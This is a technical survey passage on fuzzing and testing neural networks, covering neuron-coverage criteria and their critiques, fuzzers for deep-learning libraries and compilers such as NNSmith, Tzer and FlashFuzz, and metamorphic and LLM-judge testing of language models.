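To test whether training on high-coverage tests makes a network more robust, Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, retrained eight networks on test sets with different levels of coverage and then attacked them. Higher coverage didn't consistently improve accuracy under attack. Retraining on coverage-guided examples protected a network against the method that had produced them but not against gradient-based attacks, and vice versa.

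The coverage-guided methods also tended to make larger, more visible changes than the gradient methods. Yan and colleagues compare this to testing a program with inputs it was never meant to accept. If a tester distorts a photograph until people can't recognise it either, a wrong answer from the network isn't much of a fault.

They also suggest why the analogy with code coverage fails. Running a new statement in a program usually means using new functionality. But when a neuron rises from 0.49 to 0.51, it crosses a threshold of 0.5 even though the network may be doing almost exactly what it did before. The network's behavior may depend on the whole pattern of activations, which a count of active neurons largely ignores.

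### Criteria that measure whole layers

Several researchers have tried to answer this objection with criteria that use more of the pattern. *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing* (Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues, 2020) estimates how important the parts of each layer are and uses these estimates to judge how varied the tests are. *NPC* (2022) looks for paths through the network that resemble the routes through an ordinary program.

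The most ambitious of these is Neural Coverage, or NLC, which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2023. It has no threshold. For each layer, it calculates the covariance of every pair of neurons, which measures how much their outputs rise and fall together. A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, or how widely its output is spread. For a layer with *m* neurons, the coverage is

(1 / *m*²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ |covariance of neurons *i* and *j*|

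and the network's score is the sum over its layers.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, found several problems with this. The first is that adding tests can lower the score. If a neuron outputs +10 on one test and −10 on another, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, even though the larger set includes both original tests.

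Yuan and colleagues had proposed ignoring any tests that lower the score, but then the score depends on the order of the tests. If the tests with outputs of ±10 come first, the score is 100 and the others are ignored. If the tests with outputs of ±5 come first, the score starts at 25 and rises to 62.5. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, changing the order reduced the score by up to 10.42%.

NLC also loses much of the pattern that it sets out to measure. Consider two layers of three neurons, each with a variance of 4:

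| Layer | Neurons 1 and 2 | Neurons 2 and 3 | Neurons 1 and 3 | Sum of all absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 0 | 16 |
| Second | 0 | 0 | 2 | 16 |

In the first layer, the neurons form a chain, while in the second, two neurons vary together and the third is independent, yet both layers get the same score. The sum counts each pair twice. When the formula adds the layers together, one layer with large outputs can also outweigh all the others. Kim and colleagues suggest using the determinant of the covariance matrix, which would distinguish these two layers, but they acknowledge it wouldn't fix the more basic problems.

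Some of these flaws matter less for a fuzzer than for a developer who wants to know how complete a test set is. The developer needs a score with a maximum, which NLC lacks, while a fuzzer only needs to decide whether to keep an input. The order of inputs already affects that decision in ordinary fuzzers because of input shadowing. Kim and colleagues accept that NLC could still help guide test generation, apart from its tendency to fall as tests are added.

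None of this shows that NLC finds faults better than a simple count of active neurons. To rank the criteria, Yuan and colleagues assumed that a good one should score a set of adversarial examples above a set of ordinary images, which presupposes the link between coverage and faults that the critics dispute. Kim and colleagues point out that a test set made up entirely of unusual cases can reveal many faults and still leave most normal behaviour untested.

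### Activation coverage for language models

Most of this research used image classifiers. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) applied seven criteria to language models, including BERT, T5 and Llama 2. These were the simple count, the three based on training ranges, two versions of NLC, and one that looks for causal links between neurons. It left out the importance and path criteria because they rely on tracing a decision back through the layers, which works for classifiers but not for models that generate text.

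One experiment used 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly, along with two altered versions of each. Both versions had small changes such as misspellings, but the model still classified one correctly and got the other wrong. If coverage detects faults, the misclassified versions should add more coverage than the correctly classified ones.

Adding harmful versions of the texts raised coverage by only 0.32% more on average than adding harmless ones. In models that generate text one piece at a time, for example, strong activation coverage rose by 22.6 percentage points with the harmful versions and 21.8 with the harmless ones. Many of the differences were statistically significant, so coverage does seem to carry some information about errors, but nearly all of the increase came from the texts being new. NLC did worse. Its score fell in every classification test when the researchers added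 inputs that made the model fail.

The criteria were better at measuring variety. Ren and colleagues compared a set of different texts with sets made mostly of near-copies, and the criteria ranked them in the expected order in 26 of 33 classification tests. When the sets differed in how many categories of text they included, the order was right in 30 of 33 tests. A developer could use these scores to choose a varied sample of texts for people to label.

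The researchers also tested coverage as feedback for a fuzzer. Each method started from 1,000 texts and generated 10,000 new ones by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses or repeating words.

| Feedback | Texts that changed the model's answer | Reported time for coverage-guided runs |
|---|---|---|
| None (random mutation) | 1,589 | |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 | 97 seconds |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 | 115 seconds |
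| Strong activation coverage | 1,801 | 157 seconds |
| All three | 2,045 | 265 seconds |

Ren and colleagues call the improvement slight because using all three criteria raised the share of successful texts by only 4.56 percentage points over random mutation, from 15.89% to 20.45%. In relative terms, that is 29% more failures found, which would be worthwhile if it took no extra work.

It is less clear whether it is worth the time, because the paper doesn't report how long random mutation took. At its success rate, random mutation would need about 2,870 more texts to find the extra 456 failures. If the 265 seconds are all additional time, random mutation would be faster at any rate above 11 texts a second. A graphics card can normally classify short texts much faster than that, at least with the smaller models.

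Another possible explanation for the gain is that the coverage-guided fuzzer could mutate a text it had already mutated, while random mutation worked from the original texts. Several rounds of changes are more likely than a single round to alter both the model's answer and the meaning of the text. A fairer baseline would keep the same number of mutated texts for further mutation but choose them at random.

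On translation and summarisation, mutation made the models' output less similar to reference texts. A standard similarity score fell by 7.11% with random mutation and by 10.65% with all three criteria, which took more than two hours. Recording activations takes longer as models grow, so it would take much longer for a current model than for the models in this study, which date from 2018 to 2023. Most companies that sell access to their models also don't let outside testers see the activations.

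### Running many inputs at once

Another way to improve fuzzing for networks is to make it faster. Tools such as DeepHunter, an early coverage-guided fuzzer for image classifiers, ran one input at a time, a practice carried over from ordinary fuzzers, although a graphics card can process a whole batch in little more time than a single input. TensorFuzz already ran the network on batches, but it mutated the inputs and checked their coverage outside the batched computation.

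Zhang and Sui (2026), in *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks*, ran the entire fuzzing loop in batches. Each item in a batch has its own allowed range for every input number and its own rule for the output, usually that the predicted class must stay the same. Zhang and Sui add these ranges and rules to the network as extra layers, so a single pass also checks for failures.

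The new method also scales each mutation to the input's allowed range. Suppose one input can vary from 0 to 100 and another from 0 to 1. A fixed step of 0.1 would barely change the first, and a fixed step of 10 would overshoot the second. With the scale set to 0.1, the method moves the first by 10 and the second by 0.1.

On six image classifiers and more than 400 sets of rules, the system ran up to 40 times as many inputs as one-at-a-time fuzzing and found up to four times as many violations in the same time. The smaller gain in violations is consistent with the easiest ones turning up first, as in ordinary fuzzing. The system still uses neuron coverage to decide which inputs to keep, but its advantage comes from speed and better step sizes, so these results don't settle the dispute over coverage.

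### Networks that act over time

A network that drives a car chooses an action many times a second and, unlike an image classifier's answers, each action affects its next input. DeepXplore tested its steering networks on single photographs, which can make an error look more or less serious than it is. One wrong steering angle may do no harm if the network corrects it in the next frame, while a series of tiny errors can take the car off the road.

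MDPFuzz, which Pang, Yuan and Wang introduced in 2022, tests the whole sequence. The name refers to a Markov decision process, a Markov chain with an agent in it. In each state, the agent takes an action that affects the next state, and it receives a reward. In simulated driving, the state might include the position and speed of every nearby car, and the reward might be higher for making progress safely.

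The fuzzer mutates only the starting state, for example by moving another car back two metres or making it slightly faster. The simulator and the network then produce the rest of the sequence. The oracle checks for a dangerous state such as a collision. If there is none, MDPFuzz keeps the starting state when the sequence was unusual or the total reward was lower than before. A lower reward suggests that the network came closer to failing.

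To measure how unusual a sequence is, MDPFuzz learns from earlier runs how common each state is and how often one state follows another. It then multiplies the probabilities together:

probability of the sequence = (probability of the starting state) × (probability of each later state, given the one before it)

The numbers in this example are invented:

| Sequence | Starting state | First change | Second change | Whole sequence |
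|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car ahead slows down, and the network brakes | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| The car ahead slows down, and the network swerves | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

Both sequences begin the same way, so a fuzzer that compared only starting states couldn't distinguish them. The second is 50 times less likely, and MDPFuzz would keep its starting state if the probability was below a set limit. Real states are continuous, so MDPFuzz uses probability densities instead of probabilities. It doesn't need access to the network's neurons, so it can also test controllers that aren't neural networks.

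MDPFuzz gives more energy to starting states where a small change has a large effect on the total reward. In 12-hour campaigns on driving, aircraft collision avoidance and game-like tasks, it found more than 80 failing sequences for each controller.

A tester has to make sure that failure is avoidable from each starting state. If a mutation puts another car one metre in front of a fast-moving vehicle, no driver could avoid the crash, so it isn't evidence of a fault in the network. A faulty harness that crashes a correct library creates the same problem. Each invalid run also wastes far more time than in ordinary fuzzing, because a single driving scenario can take seconds or minutes to simulate.

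The value of this feedback is also in dispute. In 2024, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues rebuilt MDPFuzz and tested it on the original tasks and several new ones. In most cases, MDPFuzz found more failures when they removed only its measure of how unusual a sequence was.

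## Fuzzing the libraries and compilers that run models

A trained network can give a wrong answer because training produced bad weights, or because the software that runs it did the arithmetic incorrectly. In *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a compiler bug of the second kind that kept the language model OLMo from converging during training. This software is ordinary code with branches, so code coverage is useful feedback again. The hard parts are generating inputs that the software accepts and recognising a wrong answer when the right one is a long list of approximate numbers.

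### The software under a model

Most developers write models in Python with a library such as PyTorch or TensorFlow. These libraries work on tensors, which are grids of numbers with any number of dimensions. An operator, such as matrix multiplication, is a function that takes and returns tensors. The operator's Python function passes the tensors to C++ code, which runs a kernel, the low-level routine that does the arithmetic on a particular type of chip. An operator usually has one kernel for ordinary processors (CPUs) and another for graphics processors (GPUs). Programmers often write GPU kernels by hand for speed and calculate memory addresses themselves, which makes memory errors easy to introduce.

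Running operators one at a time is slow, partly because each result has to be written to memory and read back. A deep-learning compiler takes a computation graph, which lists a model's operators and the tensors that flow between them, and turns it into faster machine code through a series of passes that each rewrite the program. One pass might fuse an addition and the operator after it into a single kernel. Widely used compilers include TVM, Google's XLA, and PyTorch's torch.compile.

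### Why random bytes fail

Matrix multiplication shows the problem:

```
A has shape (2, 3)
B has shape (3, 4)
multiply(A, B) gives a tensor of shape (2, 4)
```

Multiplying tensor A by tensor B works only if the second dimension of A equals the first dimension of B and both tensors hold the same type of number. If a harness read each dimension as a random four-byte number, the two dimensions would match about once in 4.3 billion tries. If it instead chose from only 16 sizes and 12 number types, the chance of a valid input would be 1/16 × 1/12, or 1 in 192. For a chain of three multiplications, each with a new random matrix, the chance would be about 1 in 7 million. The library rejects the other inputs before any kernel runs.

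Many operators have more rules than this. For example, TensorFlow's image operator Conv2D takes an image tensor and a filter tensor, which must each have four dimensions, have compatible shapes, and use one of six number types. It also takes a list of four step sizes that must begin and end with 1.

### Earlier ways to build valid inputs

One approach is to collect the rules for each function's arguments and have a constraint solver find arguments that satisfy them. *Testing Deep Learning Libraries via Neurosymbolic Constraint Learning* (2026) describes a version called Centaur, in which a language model helps learn the rules. Over 98% of its inputs were valid on both PyTorch and TensorFlow, and it found 26 bugs, 18 of which developers had confirmed.

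Testing one function at a time can't show how a compiler handles whole graphs. *NNSmith* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2022) generates graphs that are valid by construction. Each operator has a short specification of the inputs it accepts and the shape of its output. NNSmith adds one operator at a time, using a solver to check that it fits the rest of the graph.

On its own, the solver tends to choose the smallest allowed values, such as a size of 1 for every dimension, which can hide bugs. In one test, TVM crashed when it added a tensor of shape (1, 1, 48) to the output of an earlier operator, but not when the shape was (1, 1, 1). NNSmith therefore has the solver pick sizes from randomly chosen ranges, where each range is twice as wide as the one below it. Its developers took this idea from AFL's hit-count buckets. NNSmith found 72 new bugs in four systems, and those systems' developers had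 fixed 51 of them when the paper appeared.

Tzer, a fuzzer for TVM, is closer to the basic greybox loop. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Coverage-Guided Tensor Compiler Fuzzing with Joint IR-Pass Mutation*, found that general-purpose fuzzers spend most of their time in the compiler's parser. Tzer avoids this by mutating TVM's intermediate code, the form of the program that the compiler works on between the graph and the machine code. Its mutators know the syntax and which variables are available, so they can replace or delete part of a condition without breaking the program:

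```
seed:         while a == 5 and b > 3
replacement:  while a == 5 or b > 3
deletion:     while b > 3
```

Other mutators add nested loops, memory operations and threads, which tensor compilers put much of their effort into optimising.

A seed in Tzer consists of a piece of intermediate code and a sequence of passes. Tzer usually mutates the code and keeps the result if it increases the compiler's coverage. After a set number of failures in a row, it tries a different sequence of passes on the same code. Tzer reached 75% more coverage than the next best fuzzer in its evaluation and found 49 new bugs.

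TitanFuzz has language models write short programs that call the library being tested. According to *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Fuzzers* (2022), OpenAI's Codex writes the first programs, and a second model varies them by filling in gaps. TitanFuzz found 65 bugs, and developers confirmed 41 of them as previously unknown. *Large Language Models are Edge-Case Fuzzers* (2023) reports that TitanFuzz can find bugs triggered by complex sequences of calls, which tools that test one function at a time can't produce.

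### FlashFuzz

In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Coverage-Guided Fuzzing for Testing Deep Learning Library APIs*, Qin, Naziri and colleagues (2025) asked whether ordinary libFuzzer could compete with these specialised tools with a good harness for each function. Their system, FlashFuzz, uses a language model to write each harness once, and libFuzzer then generates inputs at full speed.

The model, Claude Sonnet 4, receives the function's documentation, a template for the harness, and helper functions that turn bytes into tensors. FlashFuzz checks that the harness compiles and calls the right function. If either check fails, FlashFuzz prompts the model again with a description of the problem.

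For PyTorch's remainder function, `fmod`, the harness reads the start of an input like this:

| Part of the input | Value | Calculation | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| First byte | 19 | 19 mod 12 = 7 | 32-bit floating-point numbers |
| Second byte | 10 | 10 mod 4 = 2 | Two dimensions |
| Next 8 bytes | Two four-byte numbers | Each mod 16 | Shape (3, 4) |
| Next 48 bytes | Twelve four-byte numbers | None | The tensor's contents |

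The remainder operation (mod) maps any byte to an allowed choice, so the fuzzer can mutate the bytes freely. But if it changes the second byte from 10 to 11, the tensor gets a third dimension, which changes the meaning of all the later bytes. Zest's generators have the same weakness.

To keep the fuzzer from breaking rules that connect several arguments, the harness must also set some values itself instead of letting the fuzzer choose them. For Conv2D, it always creates four-dimensional tensors, writes the required 1s into the list of step sizes, and copies the image's number of channels into the filter's shape.

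FlashFuzz produced working harnesses for 1,151 of 1,576 PyTorch functions and 662 of 1,452 TensorFlow functions. Most of the failures were compilation or linking errors.

Qin and colleagues compared FlashFuzz with TitanFuzz and with ACETest and Pathfinder, two tools that infer constraints from the library's C++ code. ACETest traces the code that rejects bad arguments, and Pathfinder infers rules from the branches that earlier inputs took. Each tool had ten minutes per function. The table gives the rival's result first and FlashFuzz's second, and each row covers only the functions that both support. The crash counts come from newer library versions than the results in the other columns.

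| Library and rival | Inputs, in millions | Valid inputs | Unique crashes | Crashes both found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, ACETest | 9.3 / 158 | 53% / 66% | 0 / 5 | 0 |
| PyTorch, Pathfinder | 58 / 270 | 62% / 63% | 0 / 5 | 0 |
| PyTorch, TitanFuzz | 0.2 / 244 | 61% / 66% | 1 / 17 | 0 |
| TensorFlow, ACETest | 38 / 39 | 39% / 95% | 3 / 21 | 2 |
| TensorFlow, Pathfinder | 20 / 35 | 18% / 95% | 5 / 16 | 4 |
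| TensorFlow, TitanFuzz | 0.1 / 59 | 54% / 92% | 13 / 25 | 1 |

The paper reports that FlashFuzz reached 101% to 213% more coverage than the baselines. That range can't be true of every pairing, because the paper also calls FlashFuzz's lead on TensorFlow marginal against TitanFuzz throughout and against ACETest after three minutes. On TensorFlow, FlashFuzz ran over 500 times as many inputs as TitanFuzz but reached almost the same coverage. TitanFuzz also found 12 crashes there that FlashFuzz missed, although it used a model with only 7 billion parameters. Programs written by a model can evidently reach some states that fast mutation of a single call does not.

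In longer campaigns of eight hours per function, FlashFuzz found 42 new bugs, 20 in PyTorch and 22 in TensorFlow. Developers had fixed eight when the paper was written. One of the bugs was in a PyTorch function that lists combinations of elements. To list groups of ten from 11 numbers, with repeats allowed, the function had to build all 11¹⁰ ordered sequences, about 26 billion, before filtering them down to the 184,756 it needed. It used up memory and hung.

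### How much the harness matters

Qin and colleagues also removed parts of the model's prompt and repeated the ten-minute runs on 100 functions per library. They used the same fuzzing engine each time, so the differences in results come from the harnesses.

| Prompt | PyTorch: valid inputs | PyTorch: branches | PyTorch: crashes | TensorFlow: valid inputs | TensorFlow: branches | TensorFlow: crashes |
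|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 65% | 2,501 | 2 | 93% | 1,336 | 9 |
| No documentation | 34% | 1,985 | 2 | 61% | 593 | 9 |
| No helper functions | 77% | 1,140 | 0 | 76% | 581 | 0 |
| Neither | 24% | 420 | 0 | 54% | 356 | 1 |

With the full prompt, libFuzzer covered six times as many PyTorch branches as it did with neither aid. Without the helper functions, a larger share of the PyTorch inputs was valid, but coverage fell by over half, probably because the harnesses built a narrower range of tensors.

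These results show that a standard coverage-guided fuzzer with good harnesses can match or beat tools built specially for these libraries. Qin and colleagues never ran the same harnesses without coverage feedback, so it is unclear how much the feedback contributed. Vikram and Padhye ran that comparison on Java libraries and found that feedback made no significant difference to their model-written generators. FlashFuzz's advantage may therefore come mostly from fast execution and good harnesses. Coverage-guided fuzzing is still a reasonable baseline for future tools, as Qin and colleagues recommend.

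### GPU-Fuzz and memory errors

Ordinary sanitizers don't check memory accesses inside a GPU kernel, so *GPU-Fuzz* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) ran each test under compute-sanitizer, NVIDIA's tool for detecting memory errors in GPU kernels. It also focused on operator parameters, because these determine which memory addresses a kernel uses.

GPU-Fuzz doesn't use coverage feedback. Instead, it describes each operator with formulas and asks a solver for values that fit. The size of a convolution's output, for example, is

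output = (input + 2 × padding − dilation × (kernel − 1) − 1) / stride + 1

where the kernel here is the small filter that slides over the image, the stride is how far it moves each time, and dilation is the spacing between its elements. An input of 128, padding of 1, dilation of 1, kernel of 5 and stride of 1 give an output of 126. GPU-Fuzz then picks one parameter at random and forbids its current value, so the solver has to find a different combination. Two of the researchers spent about a month extracting 45 constraints for 13 operators from the documentation.

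The tool found 13 new bugs in PyTorch, TensorFlow and PaddlePaddle. The paper's conclusion describes most of them as silent memory errors, but its list of bugs classifies only five as silent memory corruption. Most of the others caused an error message or stopped the program. In one PyTorch bug, the code counted a tensor's elements with a 64-bit number and then copied the count into a 32-bit one. For a large enough tensor, the count didn't fit, and the kernel wrote outside its allocated memory.

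In five four-hour runs on PyTorch, GPU-Fuzz reported an average of 26 memory errors and 80 configuration errors per run. NNSmith reported 293 inconsistent outputs, three exceptions and no memory errors. These counts must include many repeats, since GPU-Fuzz found only 13 distinct bugs in the whole project. NNSmith explores operator parameters less thoroughly, but it also couldn't have reported a silent memory error unless its tests ran under compute-sanitizer, so the comparison doesn't show how much each difference affected the results.

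### Telling a bug from a rounding difference

Compute-sanitizer can't detect a kernel that uses memory correctly but calculates the wrong number. To catch these errors, fuzzers compare the results of two runs that should agree. FlashFuzz compares the CPU with the GPU, Tzer compares lightly optimised code with fully optimised code, and NNSmith compares compiled models with uncompiled ones in PyTorch.

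Correct programs can give different results for the same calculation because computers round the result of each operation. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0. Doing the subtraction first and then adding 1 gives 1. Compilers and GPUs often change the order of additions to save time, so small differences are normal.

Fuzzers therefore allow a tolerance. A common rule accepts two numbers if

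difference ≤ absolute tolerance + relative tolerance × size of the reference value

FlashFuzz sets the absolute tolerance to 0.001 and the relative tolerance to 0.01. Applied to some invented results, those settings give:

| CPU result (reference) | GPU result | Difference | Allowed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100.9 | 0.9 | 1.001 | Accept |
| 100 | 102 | 2 | 1.001 | Report |
| 0.0001 | 0.0009 | 0.0008 | 0.001001 | Accept |

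The last GPU result is nine times too large, but the check misses the error because it falls within the absolute tolerance. A tighter tolerance would catch it but also produce more false alarms. Even with these settings, PyTorch's developers rejected four of FlashFuzz's reports, some because they considered the difference between the CPU and GPU results acceptable.

Invalid numbers can also make comparisons between programs misleading. The square root of a negative number gives NaN, short for "not a number", which doesn't equal anything, including itself, so two correct programs that both return NaN seem to disagree. Infinity does equal itself, so it can hide a real difference. With random inputs and weights, 56.8% of NNSmith's 20-operator graphs produced NaN or infinity. NNSmith looks for the first operator that produces either one and uses gradients to adjust the inputs until every operator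 gives an ordinary number, which works for 98% of its graphs.

### What Google learned from testing XLA

*XLA from the Trenches* (Cano, Saadat and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google looks for wrong results in XLA code for TPUs, its own AI chips. XLA already had nearly 200,000 distinct test cases, but serious bugs were still reaching users. The new testing has led to fixes for over 142 bugs, most of them silent wrong results, and another 103 are under review.

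Some of the tests come from an autotuner, a tool that Google already used to make models faster. It runs real operations from Google's models with many unusual settings to find the fastest ones. Google added a check that compares each result with the one from the default settings, so performance tuning also tests correctness with almost no extra work. The check caught one bug a few days before the bug reduced a customer's evaluation scores by a factor of 100. The fix wasn't ready in time, and engineers took later reports more seriously.

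AI agents do much of the remaining work, including reading the compiler's code, writing fuzzers for particular passes and drafting fixes for people to review. Without guidance, they mostly found crashes, which are easy to detect, so Google directed them towards silent errors. This partly explains the high share of silent errors.

False alarms were a major obstacle. Cano and colleagues consider even a 5% rate unacceptable, because engineers who waste hours on a false report start ignoring the real ones. Google's tools now work backwards from each operator to find safe input ranges, and the reference program imitates the TPU's own approximations. When a fuzzer-made program passes the compiler's checks but breaks a documented rule that the compiler doesn't enforce, an agent corrects the fuzzer instead of filing a bug.

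One of Google's bugs shows why a fixed tolerance can fail. A program rounded numbers to 16 bits and subtracted the results from the originals to measure the rounding error. The compiled code skipped the rounding, so every answer was zero. For numbers between 1 and 2, the correct answer is never more than about 0.0005, so FlashFuzz's absolute tolerance would have accepted zero. Google's tool ranked operations by relative error, which was 100% here, so this one came first.

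### Bugs these fuzzers miss

Silent errors are common in PyTorch's compiler. Of the 296 issues that PyTorch's developers marked as high priority in the year to April 2025, 57 were wrong results from torch.compile, almost as many as were torch.compile crashes. Li, Li and colleagues tested whether five existing fuzzers could find 77 such silent errors that developers had already fixed. They ran each fuzzer's failing tests before and after every fix, and counted a bug as found if a test stopped failing.

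| Where the bug was | Bugs | Found by at least one fuzzer |
|---|---|---|
| Capturing the graph from Python | 15 | 0 |
| Translating and optimising operators | 33 | 17 |
| Handling memory | 22 | 6 |
| Elsewhere | 7 | 3 |

The five fuzzers together found 26 bugs. NNSmith found four, and the best two found 12 each. For 13 of the 16 operator bugs they all missed, at least one fuzzer had tested the right operator, but never with the boundary parameters or extreme values needed to trigger the bug. Jazzer had the same problem when it ran vulnerable Java code without triggering the fault.

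The graph-capture bugs have a different cause. TVM takes a finished graph, but torch.compile has to build one from a Python program. Its front end, TorchDynamo, simulates the program with placeholders instead of real values and records the tensor operations. *Demystifying Deep Learning Compiler Frontend Bugs* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 123 TorchDynamo bugs and found that 48 mainly involved custom classes or containers such as lists, compared with eight for tensor operations. In one case, a class defined its own "equal" comparison, but TorchDynamo ignored it when the program used "not equal", so the compiled program gave a different answer from the original.

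A fuzzer that only connects tensor operators never generates such a class. FlashFuzz can't find these bugs either, because it calls the C++ functions directly and skips Python. A better generator alone wouldn't catch four of the 15 graph-capture bugs that the fuzzers missed. Those four needed a different oracle, such as running the compiled model several times with different inputs, rather than once as the usual comparison does, and checking that the output changes.

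Tests based on past bugs have done better here. Yuan and colleagues gave GPT-5 descriptions of the bug causes they had identified and asked for ten tests of each. Of the 170 tests, 23 revealed new bugs, and developers confirmed 15. Some of the bugs had the same cause as an earlier bug because the fix had covered only the reported case. Li, Li and colleagues had a language model mutate existing tests to match known bug patterns, and found 23 new silent errors. Developers confirmed all of them and marked 14 as high priority.

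*LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) turns this idea into a feedback loop. Its fuzzer takes a known bug in one function and writes tests for similar functions, with an oracle suited to each. When it finds another bug, it adds to its queue the ten functions most similar to the one where it found the bug. Because each new bug guides the search, the fuzzer can find a mistake that developers repeated across a library, but it needs a known bug to start from.

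## Fuzzing prompts and agents

A language model takes text and returns text, so a fuzzer can test it by rewriting prompts and checking the answers. Each part of the basic loop has a counterpart:

| Part of the loop | Ordinary program | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | A valid file | A prompt, such as a question from a test set |
| Mutation | Flip a bit or copy a block | Reword the question or change a name in it |
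| Feedback | The edges that ran | A score for the answer |
| Oracle | A crash or a sanitizer report | A rule, or a second model that judges the answer |

A rule is enough to check an answer with a fixed form, such as a number. For free text, testers often ask a second language model, the judge, whether the answer is acceptable. Researchers have also used this fuzzing loop to search for prompts that get around a model's safeguards.

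### What the loop loses

Code coverage can't guide the fuzzing of language models or other trained networks. If the fuzzer also can't access the model's activations, it often has only the model's answers to work with.

Ordinary mutators don't suit prompts either. Milev, Balunović and colleagues (2025) report in *ToolFuzz* that they ran AFL for several hours on an AI agent's tool without producing a single input that resembled a realistic request.

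Each run also takes seconds or minutes and costs money. In *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (2026), Kahani and Bagherzadeh spent about 11 hours testing ten small systems of agents and made 3,637 calls to the model that wrote the tests. AFL++ could run over 100 million inputs on a fast target in that time. *ChainFuzzer* (2026) describes a fuzzer for agents and gives its efficiency as 3.02 vulnerabilities per million tokens, the pieces of text that models process and companies charge for.

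Answers also vary between runs, because a model normally picks each token partly at random. If a prompt causes a failure 30% of the time, five runs will all miss it about 17% of the time. Random variation can also look like new behaviour and fill the corpus with useless seeds, as unstable coverage does in ordinary fuzzing. Testers can remove most of the variation by making the model always pick the most probable token, but the test then no longer matches how people normally use the model.

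### Checking answers against each other

Nobody can write down the right answers to millions of generated prompts. Metamorphic testing, which three researchers proposed in 1998, doesn't require them because it compares the answers to two related inputs. A tester may not know the square of a large number, but does know that changing the number's sign shouldn't change its square. For a language model, the simplest rule is that rephrasing a question shouldn't change the answer. Under other rules, the answer should change. If a prompt includes the sentence "Ann is Ben's mother", swapping the names should reverse the relationship in the model's answer.

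Unlike differential testing, which needs two implementations, metamorphic testing needs only one. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) describes the largest study of the method on language models. The research group collected 191 rules from 1,024 papers and implemented 36 in a tool. *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026) describes the tool, which needs no human-labelled data. In about 560,000 tests of GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, the models broke the rules 18% of the time on average, and up to 80% for individual rules.

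The researchers checked 937 of these failures by hand and found that about 62% were real and the rest were false alarms. If that sample was typical, the true failure rate was about 11%. Some false alarms occurred because the rewriting changed the meaning of the input, and others because the two answers were different but both acceptable. The tool also used a similarity score to decide whether two answers meant the same thing, so errors in that score became errors in the oracle.

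In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tried harder to keep the meaning fixed. They used GPT-4.1 mini to rephrase questions from four benchmarks and discarded any version that shared 80% or more of its words with the original. GPT-4.1 mini then checked that each remaining version asked for the same information as the original, and a separate model checked that the two implied each other. The team tested 13 models, with the randomness in the models' answers turned off.

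Overall accuracy usually changed by less than five percentage points, even though results on many individual questions changed. The table shows the results for GPT-3.5 on two benchmarks of factual questions. The majority grade is the grade the model received most often across all versions of a question.

| | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original wording | 9.1% | 52.3% |
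| Accuracy by majority grade | 6.8% | 52.7% |
| Questions where the original and majority grades differ | 21.8% | 16.5% |
| Questions with conflicting grades among their versions | 39.8% | 30.8% |

On TruthfulQA, accuracy barely changed because the model began to miss about as many questions as it began to answer correctly. A fuzzer that compares answers question by question would find these failures, which don't show up in a benchmark average.

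The graders could also mark a question as not attempted, so some grade changes weren't switches between right and wrong. On SimpleQA, the model got so few questions right that at least a quarter of the differences between original and majority grades must have been between a wrong answer and no answer. These differences are less serious than a correct answer becoming wrong.

On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, all 13 models had lower average accuracy across the different wordings than on the original wording, by 3.3 to 6.4 points. People who checked about 1,250 pairs of questions agreed that the two had the same meaning in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the benchmark, so rewordings that changed the meaning could account for part of a drop this small. The study's models, which include GPT-4.1 and the Qwen 3 family, date from 2025 or earlier, and current models may be more consistent.

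The two studies tested the oracle that a prompt fuzzer needs. Neither used feedback to choose later inputs, so they did not test whether a greybox search would find inconsistencies faster than random rewriting.

### How a judge distorts the count

A judge can miss real failures and can also report failures in good answers. The second kind of error matters most when real failures are rare. Suppose a fuzzer collects 10,000 answers, and the judge catches 90% of the bad ones but wrongly flags 5% of the good ones:

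| True failure rate | Real failures | Real failures flagged | Good answers flagged | Total reports | Share of reports that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,800 | 400 | 2,200 | 82% |
| 1% | 100 | 90 | 495 | 585 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9 | 500 | 509 | 2% |

The judge is equally accurate in all three rows. When the true failure rate is 1%, it reports almost six times as many failures as there are. If developers then fixed nine-tenths of the real failures, the true rate would fall to 0.1%, but the number of reported failures would fall by only 13%.

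A tester can correct the total by having people label a sample of the same answers, called a calibration set, and measuring the judge's error rates on it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this approach, along with confidence intervals that cover uncertainty in both the test and the calibration set. The corrected rate is

true failure rate = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (share of failures caught − false-positive rate)

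For the middle row, this is (5.85% − 5%) / (90% − 5%), or 1%. But the result is very sensitive to the estimated false-positive rate. If the tester had estimated 4% instead of 5%, the corrected failure rate would be 2.2%, and an estimate of 6% would give a negative number. A sample of 200 good answers could easily produce either error. The correction applies only to the total, so someone still has to find the 90 real failures among the 585 reports.

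When the same judge scores two models, it may make more mistakes on one model's answers than on the other's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one calibration set for both models without a reason to think the judge's error rates match. When the models are nearly tied, a small remaining bias can make the worse one look better.

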